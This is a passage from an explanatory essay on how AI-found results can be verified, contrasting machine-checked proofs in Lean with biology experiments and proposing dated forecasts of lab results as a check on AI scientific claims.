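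A computer can check such a result if someone, or the model itself, writes the statement and the proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but that is usually far less work than checking the whole proof.

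A checked proof is just as certain if a model found it after a million failures as if it found it on the first try. The number of attempts matters much more for a biological pattern. If each of the 3,564 partner families had a 1% chance of looking striking by chance alone, about 36 would, and only further work could separate them from the real discoveries.

Checking a proof does not settle who deserves credit for it or how important it is, so both are as open to dispute in mathematics as in biology. *Media Monitor* recounts that a mathematician alleged that OpenAI's models had used some of his work without credit, and that a writer in Scientific American asked whether the million-dollar problem was the one that really mattered.

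Solving a famous open problem is strong evidence that a model can reason. The model has no published solution to reproduce, and a long argument fails if any necessary step is wrong. Scientists need the same ability when they derive equations, design algorithms or check whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

Experimental scientists also have to find out whether their premises are true. A mathematician can take the axioms as given, but a biologist has to check whether the reagent was contaminated or the cells were already dying. Testing ideas is also much slower than in mathematics. An agent that needs one minute per attempt can try 10,000 approaches to a proof in a week, while 10,000 experiments at one day each would take 27 years.

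GPT-6 Astra proved a new theorem about the gaps between prime numbers, but it met none of LabBench's criteria for choosing which experiment to run first.

Forecasts of experiments could give biology some of the advantages of a checkable proof. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) presents a 116-task benchmark based on the principle that a model should predict a laboratory result before anyone runs the experiment. Its historical example is Mendeleev, who used his periodic table to predict the density and atomic weight of gallium years before chemists isolated it. A result that does not exist yet cannot be in a model's training data, and a dated forecast leaves less room for dispute about what information the model had beforehand. Claude's agents could forecast what the ART enzyme copies and which mutations would stop it before Anthropic's scientists run the tests. Correct, specific forecasts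 would answer much of Harrington's objection because they would concern what the system does.
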